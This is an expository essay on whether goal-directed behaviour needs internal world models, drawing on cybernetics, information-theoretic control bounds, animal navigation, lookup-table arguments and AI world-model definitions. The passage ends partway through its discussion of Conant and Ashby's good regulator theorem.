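# Does Goal-Directed Behaviour Require Internal World Models or Computation?

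## What goals, models and computation mean in this question

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends to bring about a particular outcome across varying circumstances. People, other animals, bacteria and some machines all show it. The dispute is about what must happen inside a system for it to behave this way. One view is that the system needs a world model, which is information that can be used to predict how the environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions, and that it needs to compute with that model. Others hold that much successful action needs neither.

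Both sides have roots in the 1940s. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale model of the outside world in their heads, and in 1948 Edward Tolman reported that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites both as early sources of the idea that an intelligent agent tries out alternatives in a model before it acts. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) gave an account of purpose that made no reference to the inside of the system.

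### A thermostat, a bacterium, an ant and a taxi driver

A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It is a regulator, or controller, meaning a system that keeps some quantity steady or within bounds despite disturbances. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. A simple thermostat has no memory and responds only to the current temperature.

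The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a short memory. It swims in straight runs of about a second, broken by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that turn it in a largely random direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises during a run, the cell delays its next tumble. Runs in good directions therefore last longer, and the cell drifts towards the food without steering towards it. To detect a rise, the cell has to compare the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015) describe the chemistry in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. Enzymes attach small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the cell's receptors and remove them slowly enough that the tags follow the concentration with a delay of a few seconds, and this delay serves as the cell's memory.

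The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* forages more than a hundred metres from its nest on North African salt pans with almost no landmarks. It gets its direction from the sky and its distance largely from counting steps, and combines the two into a home vector, a running record of the nest's distance and direction. Biologists call this path integration. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which ants were carried from a feeding site straight to the nest entrance. Although they were surrounded by the smell of the nest and by nestmates rushing in and out, the ants ran off in the direction that would have led home from the feeder. The record also accumulates errors on ordinary trips, and according to *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, the ants finish the journey by sight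 and by following a plume of carbon dioxide from the entrance.

*Spatial decision dynamics during wayfinding* defines route planning as reviewing memory or maps to settle a sequence of actions from origin to destination. *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding* reports what London taxi drivers recalled thinking when a customer named a destination. One driver, asked for the Old Bailey, had the whole sequence at once: right, down the Strand, down Fleet Street, then left. He did not think he had pictured the building; he just knew where it was. Another had to picture the full length of Wardour Street to find a turning off it.

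### Goal-directed in a broad and a strict sense

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, which Pickering describes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The three called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because even when it runs well there is no final condition towards which it moves.

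The difference is negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time, though not always during the act. A snake striking at a frog, for example, gets no further signal from it once the strike has begun. They also distinguished predictive from non-predictive purposeful behaviour. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. They had deliberately set internal structure aside, so "predictive" describes only the cat's path and implies nothing about what is in its head.

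The thermostat, the bacterium and the taxi driver all clearly fit this broad sense. The ant is a less clear case, because no signal from the nest reaches it for most of the way home, and it keeps track internally of the gap that guides it. It still fits the broad sense, because it gets home from many different starting points.

Learning psychologists use "goal-directed" more narrowly. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) adopts a definition on which an action is goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in what it causes and to changes in the value of that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, credits Heyes and Dickinson with an earlier version that has two criteria. The agent must show knowledge of the relation between behaviour and outcome (the belief criterion) and some sort of wanting (the desire criterion). One way to test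 the desire criterion is to reduce the outcome's value and see whether the animal stops working for it. By contrast, the right stimulus triggers a habit regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

Good results alone do not show that behaviour is goal-directed in this strict sense. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) pointed out that evolution can fit an animal to its surroundings so well that its behaviour looks rational even without beliefs or desires, so researchers have to watch the animal where the usual connections between events no longer hold. They described a pigeon trained to peck at a visual signal for food. When the experimenters made each peck cancel the food, the bird gradually stopped pecking. The food then returned, the signal attracted the bird again, and it resumed pecking, and this cycle kept repeating.

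Some versions of the strict sense add a further requirement. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, require the agent to select its behaviour using an internal representation of the desired outcome. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Goal-directed behaviour then requires an internal representation by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The open question is whether everything that is goal-directed in the broad sense, meaning that it reliably reaches an outcome, needs a model, and if not, which systems do.

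### Policies, transition functions and bits

A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. For a thermostat, it might be "below 20 degrees, heat; otherwise, do not". The rule does not have to be written down, and the agent does not have to contain a copy of it. A bent strip of metal that opens and closes a switch implements the policy just as well as a line of code.

The environment's transition function, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), gives the probability of each next state *s′*, given the present state *s* and the action *a*. For example, a room might have two states, cold and warm. If the room is cold, running the heater for ten minutes might make it warm with probability 0.9 and leave it cold with probability 0.1. With the heater off, it might stay cold with probability 1. These probabilities and those for a warm room make up the whole transition function.

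Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a variable's value is. Its formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* of the possible values. If the room is cold half the time and warm half the time, its entropy is 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If it is cold nine-tenths of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because guessing "cold" is usually right.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy of the second variable minus the entropy that remains once the first is known. Suppose again that the room is cold half the time, and that a light shows whether the heater is on. If the thermostat is perfect, you can tell from the light whether the room is cold, so the mutual information between the light and the room's state is 1 bit. If the thermometer misreads one time in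 ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the room remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the heater switches at random, the mutual information is zero.

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured quantities of this kind in swimming bacteria. They counted only the information that flows from the chemical signal to the behaviour, which must be above zero for the cell to climb a gradient. Plain mutual information would also have included the correlation that arises because the cell's own movement changes the concentration it meets, even if the cell ignores those changes. Where the concentration varies over millimetres to centimetres, the cell's sensing machinery gains around a hundredth of a bit per second, while it would need about 1 bit per second to tell before every tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. The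 cells nevertheless climbed at about 66% of the highest speed possible with so little information. Later work, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), found that the limit lies inside the cell, which takes in orders of magnitude less information than the random arrival of molecules would permit.

### What people mean by a world model

The term "world model" is still used loosely in 2026. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to dynamics predictors, video generators and learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that no definition is universally accepted. A system that generates realistic video may be called a world model even if it cannot predict what an action would do.

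Part of the confusion comes from using "model" for both a record of how things stand and a means of predicting how they will change. The ant's home vector is a record of the nest's position, and it becomes false the moment an experimenter picks the ant up. The rule by which the ant updates this record with each step may already amount to a very small predictive model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require only a record. For example, they say a robot vacuum cleaner has a world model if the network that controls it represents the robot's place on a simplified floor plan, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, require prediction. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a stated bound.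 The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, find that the literature emphasises both understanding the present and predicting the future, and think that the strongest systems will need both. The predictive sense matters most for the dispute about goals, since an agent can plan only if it can anticipate what its actions will do.

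Information that an agent's behaviour encodes is also distinct from a structure that the agent uses. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, an essay from an online forum, discusses an example by the AI researcher Rohin Shah involving two players of noughts and crosses. One player works from the rules and searches through possible continuations for the best move. The other uses a lookup table, which stores a reply for every possible position. They play identically, so an observer could learn the same things about the game from either player's moves. But only the searching player consults anything that predicts what a move will lead to.

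Li and colleagues likewise deny that a program which predicts board positions from a table has a "model" of the game. In their view, a network uses a model only when it uses the modelled state to calculate its output. Experimenters can test for this by altering that state inside the network and checking whether the output changes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between models that an agent can query to simulate possible futures and predictive information that only shapes the policy as the agent learns it.

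Psychology and reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, draw much the same contrast between model-based and model-free choice. Model-based choice uses a model to predict outcomes, while model-free choice relies on stored values or habits. Many researchers associate model-based choice with goal-directed action in the strict sense and model-free choice with habit.

### Four claims of rising strength

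With these terms in place, the view that goal-directed behaviour requires models and computation comes apart into four claims.

The weakest claim is that *successful action depends on information about the environment*. A thermostat with a broken thermometer can hold the room at 20 degrees only by luck, and a bacterium that gets no information from the chemical signal does not climb the chemical gradient.

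A stronger claim is that *the agent's policy encodes how the environment works*. For example, someone who knows that a thermostat keeps a building warm, and sees it switch on an unfamiliar machine when the rooms are cold, could infer that the machine gives out heat. This person has inferred a fact about the transition function from the thermostat's policy and goal, but nothing in the thermostat needs to make the same inference. An agent that succeeds at many goals may reveal much more in this way than an agent with one simple goal, which reveals very little.

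The next claim is that *the agent uses a model to choose*. The taxi driver appears to do this when he goes over the streets in his head before setting off. The discussion of *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* gives the example of an agent that gets out of a maze by keeping its right hand on the wall. This agent does not obviously use a model, although it reaches the exit of any maze whose walls all connect.

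The final claim is that *using the model is computation*. If computation means any rule-governed change of internal states, this adds almost nothing to the claim about use, and the bacterium's comparison of past and present concentrations would also count as computation, whether or not it involves a model. Under stricter definitions, the claim adds something substantial.

Computationalists accept all four for other animals as well as humans, and the homing ant is one of their main examples. Behaviourists can accept that action depends on the environment, by which they mean present stimuli and the animal's history of reward. They can even accept that a policy encodes facts about the world, because that is a claim about behaviour. But they reject inner models as explanations, and Verschure and colleagues note that behaviourism also dismissed "goal" and "intention" as unscientific.

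Dynamical-systems theorists describe an agent and its environment as two coupled systems, each continually changing the other. They accept the dependence but generally doubt that the agent needs a model to produce it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can look again instead of predicting. Enactivists, who ground cognition in how an organism keeps itself alive, agree that organisms respond to what matters for them, but usually deny that stored models and computation explain how they do it.

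Some positions don't belong to a single camp. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as holding and updating beliefs about its environment. But the observer supplies part of that interpretation, including the goal, and the resulting model may be trivial. Richens and colleagues defend the claim about encoding for agents that succeed at a sufficiently varied set of goals, whatever their internal design. An agent can meet their conditions whether it consults a model when choosing or, like the player with the table, never consults one.

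## The argument that successful action carries knowledge of its surroundings

An argument from success alone supports the two weaker claims, that successful action depends on information about the environment and that the agent's policy encodes how the environment works. If a system hits its target more often than chance while conditions vary, either its actions vary with the conditions or it makes one fixed response that already suits them. Either way, something about the environment is built into its behaviour. A gardener who waters only when the soil is dry adjusts to conditions, and a neighbour could tell from her watering how dry the soil is. A gardener who plants only drought-resistant species makes a fixed response. He never has to test the soil, but his choice suits a dry climate and would fail in a bog, so a neighbour could still learn something about the climate from his flower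 beds.

The argument works only if the system makes a difference to the outcome. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom without needing any information. The test should therefore compare the system's success with what other actions would have achieved in the same surroundings. The match between its actions and its surroundings must also be more than luck. A gardener who picks plants blindfolded may happen to choose ones that suit the climate, but we couldn't then infer the climate from his flower beds. For a fixed response, the argument needs some process that explains why the response suits the surroundings, such as design, learning or natural selection.

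### Requisite variety

In the 1950s the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, used counting to make part of this argument exact. For example, suppose a ball lands at random in one of four compartments, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise around a round tray. A controller tries to get the ball into compartment 1, but can only push it clockwise by zero, one, two or three compartments. Balls that start in different compartments end in different compartments if they get the same push. A controller that uses only two of the pushes therefore cannot reduce the four starting positions to fewer than two final ones.

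In general, if no single response can take two disturbances to the same outcome, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called the number of possibilities "variety" and often measured it in bits, which turns the division into a subtraction:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

For the tray with two pushes, this gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit, or two final positions. This is the law of requisite variety. To hold something perfectly steady, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to cancel.

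The law has an exception for buffering, which is the variety that disappears without any action by the regulator. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term to account for it. For example, a house with thick walls stays at a fairly even temperature even if nobody touches the heating. Ashby's slogan that "only variety can destroy variety" is therefore not always true. The same page gives the example of a bacterium, which copes with a complex environment although it can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements.

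A controller with enough responses must also choose the right one. A controller that picks at random among all four pushes does no better than one that never touches the ball. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds that a regulator must "know" which action to select, and represents this knowledge, in the simplest case, as a mapping from perceived disturbances to actions. For the tray, the mapping is to push the ball by zero from compartment 1, by three from 2, by two from 3 and by one from 4. Anyone who read this list and knew the goal could work out how the compartments are arranged. The list is a policy that encodes part of the tray's transition function. In a later theorem, Roger Conant and Ashby went further and argued that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

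### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

Ashby's law counts the responses that a regulator has available. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd instead measured how far the chosen response depends on the state of the environment. They compared two kinds of controller. A blind controller (engineers say "open-loop") acts without regard to the present state, and a sighted one ("closed-loop") can let its action depend on that state. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000), they proved that each bit of information a controller gathers can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind action can remove. As a formula:

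*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X′*) ≤ *B* + *I*(*X*; *C*)

Here *X* is the state before the action, *X′* is the state after it, and *C* is the controller's action. The left side is the entropy the controller removes. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the state and the action, and *B* is the most entropy that any blind action could remove from any starting distribution.

Suppose the tray's controller now has a sensor that detects only whether the ball is in the left half (compartments 1 and 2) or the right half (3 and 4). The ball is equally likely to be in any compartment, so its position has 2 bits of entropy. Pushing the ball round rearranges the positions without merging any of them, so blind pushes remove no entropy and *B* is zero. The sensor supplies 1 bit of information, so the controller can remove at most 1 bit of entropy, leaving at least 1 bit.

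The best policy, which reaches this limit, is to leave the ball alone if it is on the left and push it on two compartments if it is on the right. The ball then always ends up in compartment 1 or 2, with equal probability, so it reaches the target half the time, compared with a quarter for a blind controller. With a sensor that identified the exact compartment, the controller would have 2 bits of information and could succeed every time.

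Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove the bound by considering each of the controller's actions separately. When the controller pushes the ball on by two, it does the same as a blind controller that always pushes by two, except that the ball starts from a narrower range of places. It therefore removes at most *B* bits from the uncertainty about the ball that remains once the action is known. The same is true of every other action, and so of the average. That remaining uncertainty averages *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*; *C*), so at least *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*; *C*) − *B* bits are left after the action. Someone who does not know which action the controller took is at least this uncertain, which gives the bound.

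*B* has to cover every starting distribution because of the narrower range. *Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, illustrates this with a game in which a computer holds a string of five binary digits and a player enters another. If the two match, the computer's string becomes 00000. If they differ, it becomes a random one of the other 31. Suppose the computer's string is equally likely to be 10101 or 11111, which is 1 bit of entropy. A player who can see the string always matches it and removes the whole bit. A blind player guesses wrongly half the time, and the random replacement raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits. If *B* were the blind player's result from this start, it would be about −2.5 bits, and the formula would wrongly imply that the sighted player could not remove any entropy. The best blind result over all starting distributions is zero, which a blind player achieves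 when only one string is possible.

The bound is a minimum, and the controller may be using far more information. In a version of the game where a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, *B* is 1 bit. Suppose a player sees the first four digits and always guesses that the fifth is 1. When all 32 strings are equally likely, this player removes 2.17 bits of entropy. An observer who saw only the results could infer that the player used at least 1.17 bits of information, though the player actually uses 4. The observer could get a closer estimate by using only strings that end in 1. The same player then removes all 4 bits of entropy, and the inferred minimum rises to 3.

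In some surroundings, control requires sensing. Touchette and Lloyd applied their bound to the logistic map, a one-line equation that can produce a chaotic sequence of numbers, in which small differences grow at each step. If every available action lets the differences grow, *B* is negative, and a controller must take in a minimum number of bits per step just to stop the uncertainty from increasing. In their simulation, the controller adjusted the equation slightly whenever the value came near a target of about 0.7355. After they switched it on at step 50, the sequence settled near the target. The sequence became irregular again as soon as they switched the controller off at step 150.

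A controller can remove entropy without succeeding. If it always put the ball in compartment 3, it would leave no uncertainty and would never hit the target. A related theorem in *Do-Divergence* is closer to the original argument about beating chance. It compares the results an agent gets with those it would get by taking the same mixture of actions without looking. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of results, in bits, cannot exceed the mutual information between the agent's observations and its actions.

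If an agent always hits its target, and the same actions taken blindly would hit it with probability *q*, the agent must therefore use at least log₂(1/*q*) bits of information. For the ball in the tray, blind pushes succeed a quarter of the time, so succeeding every time takes at least 2 bits. *Do-Divergence* uses the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that opens and closes a tiny door to gather all the molecules of a gas on one side of a container. To sort *n* molecules, the demon's actions must share at least *n* bits of information with its observations.

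### Tilting the tray

If gaps are cut in the tray's partitions, the controller can tilt the tray towards compartment 1, and the ball will roll there wherever it starts. This removes 2 bits of entropy without the controller sensing anything. The bound still holds, because *B*, the entropy a blind action can remove, has risen from zero to 2 bits. Touchette and Lloyd noted this. Their controller needs information when its actions only rearrange the possible states, but not when an action can merge many states into one.

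The theorem thus confirms the first half of the argument, about actions that vary with conditions, but does not settle the second half. Tilting works because of facts about the tray, such as the slope and the smooth floor, which the theorem treats as part of the environment. *I*(*X*; *C*) measures only the controller's information about where the ball is. *Proof Explained* lists, among its questions for further work, a version of the theorem that would also show whether a policy models the environment's dynamics.

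We can measure this other kind of fit by letting the tray itself vary. Suppose there are four equally common makes of tray, each with four levers, and a different lever lowers compartment 1 in each make. A controller that always pulls the same lever succeeds with only one of the four makes. To succeed with all of them, a controller must pull a different lever for each, so its choice of lever carries 2 bits of information about the make.

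But a controller built for only one make has zero mutual information with its surroundings, even though it pulls the right lever every time, because neither the make nor the lever ever varies. The 2 bits reappear only if we consider the other makes the builder might have designed it for. An observer who knew that the builder always matches the lever to the tray could work out the make from the lever the controller pulls. The information in a fixed response therefore depends on how the response came about.

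### What evolution can supply

Natural selection matches instinctive responses to an animal's surroundings. In 1941 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz used it to reinterpret Immanuel Kant's claim that the mind brings some knowledge to experience instead of drawing it from experience. Lorenz agreed that the individual has this knowledge before experience, but thought that the species had acquired it over its evolutionary history. He compared such knowledge to a horse's hoof, which suits the ground of the steppe before the foal stands on it, and to a fish's fin, which suits water before the fish hatches. The psychologist Donald Campbell developed the idea under the name "evolutionary epistemology". He described evolution, trial-and-error learning and science as processes of blind variation and selective retention, in which the environment removes the variants that fit it badly.

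Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brighter horizon, which on a natural beach at night is usually the sea. In a hypothetical population, half the hatchlings inherit a tendency to crawl towards the brighter side and half towards the darker, and only the first half reach the water. Before selection, the inherited tendencies carried no information about the beach. Afterwards, a biologist who had never been there could infer from the surviving turtles whether the sea was on the brighter or darker side. If both were equally likely beforehand, that is 1 bit of information. It concerns past beaches and can go out of date, as it has where hotel lights draw hatchlings inland.

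Inherited responses can be elaborate. Of two closely related species of North American mice, one digs a short, simple burrow and the other digs a long one with an escape tunnel. Young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig their own species' burrow. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used this example in 2019 to argue that much animal behaviour is largely innate. Spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours, before they have had much time to learn.

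Zador also calculated how much information the genome could hold. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four and so carries at most 2 bits, for a total of some 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has around 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them. It takes about 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to, so a full wiring list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its list would need some 63,000 bits and would fit easily in its genome. Zador concluded that in large brains the genome must specify rules for building circuits, and that this "genomic bottleneck" favours rules that work in many situations.

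Opponents of internal models can accept nearly all of this. A horse's hoof also reflects the ground on which horses evolved, but no one takes this as evidence that hooves perform calculations. If any adapted structure counts as knowledge, then every organism has knowledge, and attributing knowledge to an organism implies nothing about what happens inside it when it acts. The turtles' tendency to head for the brighter horizon is more like a belief, because it misleads them when the light comes from a hotel. Even so, the turtles may only be turning towards the light. The evolutionary argument supports the claim that a policy can encode facts about the world, but it does not show whether the agent uses a model.

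### A rule that encodes a fact about mazes

The right-hand rule for mazes shows how much a short policy can encode. It works when all the walls connect to the outer wall, because the walker follows their whole length and must reach the exit. If the walker starts with a hand on a free-standing block, the walker circles it forever.

A person who saw the wall-following rule succeed in many mazes could infer that the walls in these mazes connect. The rule encodes this fact about the whole class of mazes, but nothing about the layout of any particular one. The walker gets information about the layout from the wall, one step at a time, and can forget it immediately.

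An agent could acquire such a rule without a model. It could try simple rules at random and keep whichever got it out of the maze most often, much as selection would, and it might settle on wall-following without ever predicting where a turn would lead. One participant in the discussion of *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* assumes instead that an agent which learned the rule, rather than having it programmed in, would have inferred it from a learned model of mazes.

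In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair argues that inferring an agent's internal structure from its success requires testing it in environments varied enough that no simple trick works in all of them. If the only test is a set of mazes without loops, for example, an agent can get a perfect score just by following the wall.

### Could the agent just look up what to do?

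Computationalists hold that using encoded knowledge is computation. The classic objection uses a lookup table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour because its programmers had listed every sensible hour-long conversation. At each turn the machine finds a listed conversation that begins like the present one and gives the next line. Block thought that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to its programmers. He knew that no one could build it, but he argued that it was possible in principle, so intelligent behaviour does not guarantee intelligent processing.

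An agent could pursue any goal using a similar table that pairs every history of observations with a good action. It would only need to find the right entry. Finding an entry is computation in the broad sense that includes any rule-governed change of internal states. But the same simple procedure works whatever the table contains, and the agent never works out what to do from what it knows.

The usual reply is that the table would be far too big. An animal with 20 on-off sensors has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible readings at any moment. Over ten steps, there are (2²⁰)¹⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Even if the animal has only two actions, so that each entry takes a single bit, the table needs more than 10⁵⁰ times the capacity of the human genome. At one atom per entry, it would need the atoms of about ten billion Earths. The animal could not fill the table by learning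 either, since an eighty-year lifetime has only about 2.5 billion seconds. Altair makes the general point that a table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so it grows exponentially with time.

By the same arithmetic, an animal that responds only to its present readings could use a table, since the table would need about a million one-bit entries and take up less than a thousandth of the genome. A table covering two successive readings would need about a trillion entries, roughly 180 times what the genome could hold. A thermostat's table has two rows, and noughts and crosses has only 5,478 positions that can arise in play. The argument from size therefore rules out a general table for an agent that has to respond to long and varied histories, but not a table for a simple agent in a simple niche.

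In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood turns the reply into a test for whether a system uses a lookup table. The test applies to a sealed box that gives the right output for every input tried and contains a program of known length. A program that calculates the outputs stays the same length however many inputs the testers try, but a table must store every input and output. Harwood finds the table's smallest possible size by giving the shortest codes to the most frequent entries. If *n* inputs have *n* outputs and no entry repeats, the table takes at least 2*n* log₂(2*n*) bits, so about 500 correct answers rule out a table if the program is 10,000 bits long.

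Readers of Harwood's post objected that there is no sharp line between tables and calculation. For example, a program might divide the input by ten and then look up the answer for the remainder. One commenter went further, saying that for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood agreed that mixed cases exist, but thought that the first step of such a program captures something real about the function that a plain list of answers does not. He also accepted that ruling out tables in every part of a program would require counting the distinct outputs. This weakens the test for simple organisms, since a bacterium that only runs or tumbles has just two outputs.

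Harwood's reply helps clarify what the size argument establishes. An animal with two actions and 2²⁰⁰ possible histories has 2 to the power 2²⁰⁰ possible policies. A genome of 6 billion bits can specify at most 2 to the power 6 billion policies, a tiny fraction of the total. Any policy that fits in a genome must therefore respond in the same way to vast numbers of histories, and it can succeed only if the same action suits those histories. So a compact policy that works in varied surroundings exploits regularities in them, which is good evidence that the policy encodes how the environment works.

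The arithmetic is weaker support for the claim that the agent uses a model. A reflex, a habit and a planner's model are all far smaller than the full table, so the arithmetic does not favour one over another. The right-hand rule, for example, is extremely compact and handles mazes of any size, but it predicts nothing. To support the claim, a defender of models has to show that no simple rule could handle the tasks.

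### In the program or in its history

Another reply to the lookup table is about where the table came from. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, conjectured that wherever a program behaves like an agent, there must be an agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention. He used "agent-like architecture" to mean, roughly, a world model, a goal and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

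The second place covers Block's machine, whose programmers had to think up the sensible replies. It would also cover a noughts-and-crosses table that someone filled in by running a search program. The third covers a case in which a very simple program, with no intelligence in its history, prints every possible table, including the excellent ones. Somebody would still have to find an excellent table among the rest, and Garrabrant suggests that this task would need the missing architecture.

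The conjecture is harder to apply to evolution. Digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* are a standard example of rigid instinct. A wasp drags its prey to the burrow, then inspects the burrow before taking the prey inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects again, and may do so dozens of times. Natural selection produced this routine. If selection counts as a search, and the record that past environments left in the genes counts as a world model, then the wasp satisfies the conjecture. But so does every other adapted organism, which makes the conjecture little more than a restatement of the argument from success. If selection does not count, because it never predicts anything, the wasp's routine looks like a counterexample.

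Altair and a small team have tried to turn the conjecture into a theorem. They want a formula for the least amount of agent-like structure that an agent's program must contain, given the program's length, how long the agent has run and how well it has performed. The limit on length is meant to exclude large tables. They have not yet proved such a result, or even stated it precisely, because they still lack mathematical definitions of "structure" and of a "model". Altair says a disproof would be equally exciting, because it would show that a policy can perform well across many environments without any agent-like structure.

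## The argument that a good controller must be a model

Ashby's law and the Touchette–Lloyd bound limit what a controller can achieve with a given number of responses or bits, but they don't require it to contain a model. Kenneth Craik had argued for that stronger idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He thought that people reason by translating outside events into words, numbers or other symbols, deriving further symbols from these, and translating the result back into an expectation or an action. An engineer does the same on paper, and can discover that a girder is too thin before anyone builds the bridge. In Craik's view, a model need not look like what it models. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that works in the same way as the tides in certain essential respects.

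An animal with such a model could try out several actions in its head and prepare for dangers before they arrive. The control theorist Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, quotes Craik's remark that such prediction "saves time, expense, and even life". He also quotes Mark Twain, whose teacher on the Mississippi told him to learn the river so well that he could steer by the shape in his head and ignore the one before his eyes.

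These are reasons to think a model would be useful. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, tried to prove that a model is necessary, including for the brain. As far as they knew, people had only suggested that the brain might work by building models.

### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The theorem has three variables. *S* is the state of the system, *R* is the regulator's action, and *Z* is the outcome, which *S* and *R* together determine. In one of the paper's examples, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. *S* covers the movements of the bird and the gun, *R* is what happens in the hunter's brain, and *Z* is where the shot goes.

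In Conant and Ashby's proof, a regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of *Z* as low as possible. A "good" regulator in the theorem is therefore one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible, even if it always misses its target. Conant and Ashby also discuss the natural definition of success, which is that *Z* falls within a set of good outcomes such as hits, but they don't use it in the proof.

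The proof starts with the lemma that under an optimal regulator, each state of the system leads to only one outcome. Suppose the tray's controller sends the ball to compartment 1 from every compartment except 3. From compartment 3, it pushes the ball two compartments half the time, to compartment 1, and three compartments the other half, to compartment 2. If all four starting positions are equally likely, the ball ends in compartment 1 seven times out of eight, and the outcome has 0.54 bits of entropy. If the controller instead always pushes the ball two compartments from compartment 3, the entropy falls to zero.

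The same change works whenever one state leads to two different outcomes. The regulator can favour the outcome that is already more common overall, or either one if they are equally common. This makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. So a regulator that lets one state lead to two outcomes cannot be optimal.

An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, which Conant and Ashby regard as unnecessary complexity. If it always takes the same action in a given state, its behaviour is a function from states to actions, *R* = *h*(*S*). The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has this form. For the tray, *h* is the list that pairs each compartment with a push. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because *h* maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. They concluded that a brain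 must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival, and that their theorem founded a "theoretical neurology".

Conant and Ashby also contrasted correcting errors with anticipating causes. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds in advance, so the blood temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby called error correction "primitive", since some error must occur before it can start, and thought that higher animals had evolved towards responding to causes. Responding to causes is close to Craik's idea of preparing for what has not yet happened. However, the theorem applies to both arrangements, because it requires only that the action be a function of the system's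 state, and a reflex can meet that requirement as well as a forecast can.

### A putter fixed at 63 degrees

The paper's title refers to *every* good regulator, but Conant and Ashby accepted that some optimal regulators vary their actions needlessly and so are not models in the paper's sense. Another problem is that a regulator that always does the same thing counts as a model of whatever it regulates, because a function can give the same value for every input.

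Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), gives the example of a golfer who can set a putter at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees. The hole's position varies, but the ground always slopes so that the ball rolls in. Since every angle works, the simplest optimal regulator keeps the putter at an arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. The angle is then a function of the hole's position, as the theorem requires, but carries no information about it. The same is true of the controller that always tilts the tray towards compartment 1. The theorem therefore doesn't even show that a regulator's actions must carry information about the state of the system.

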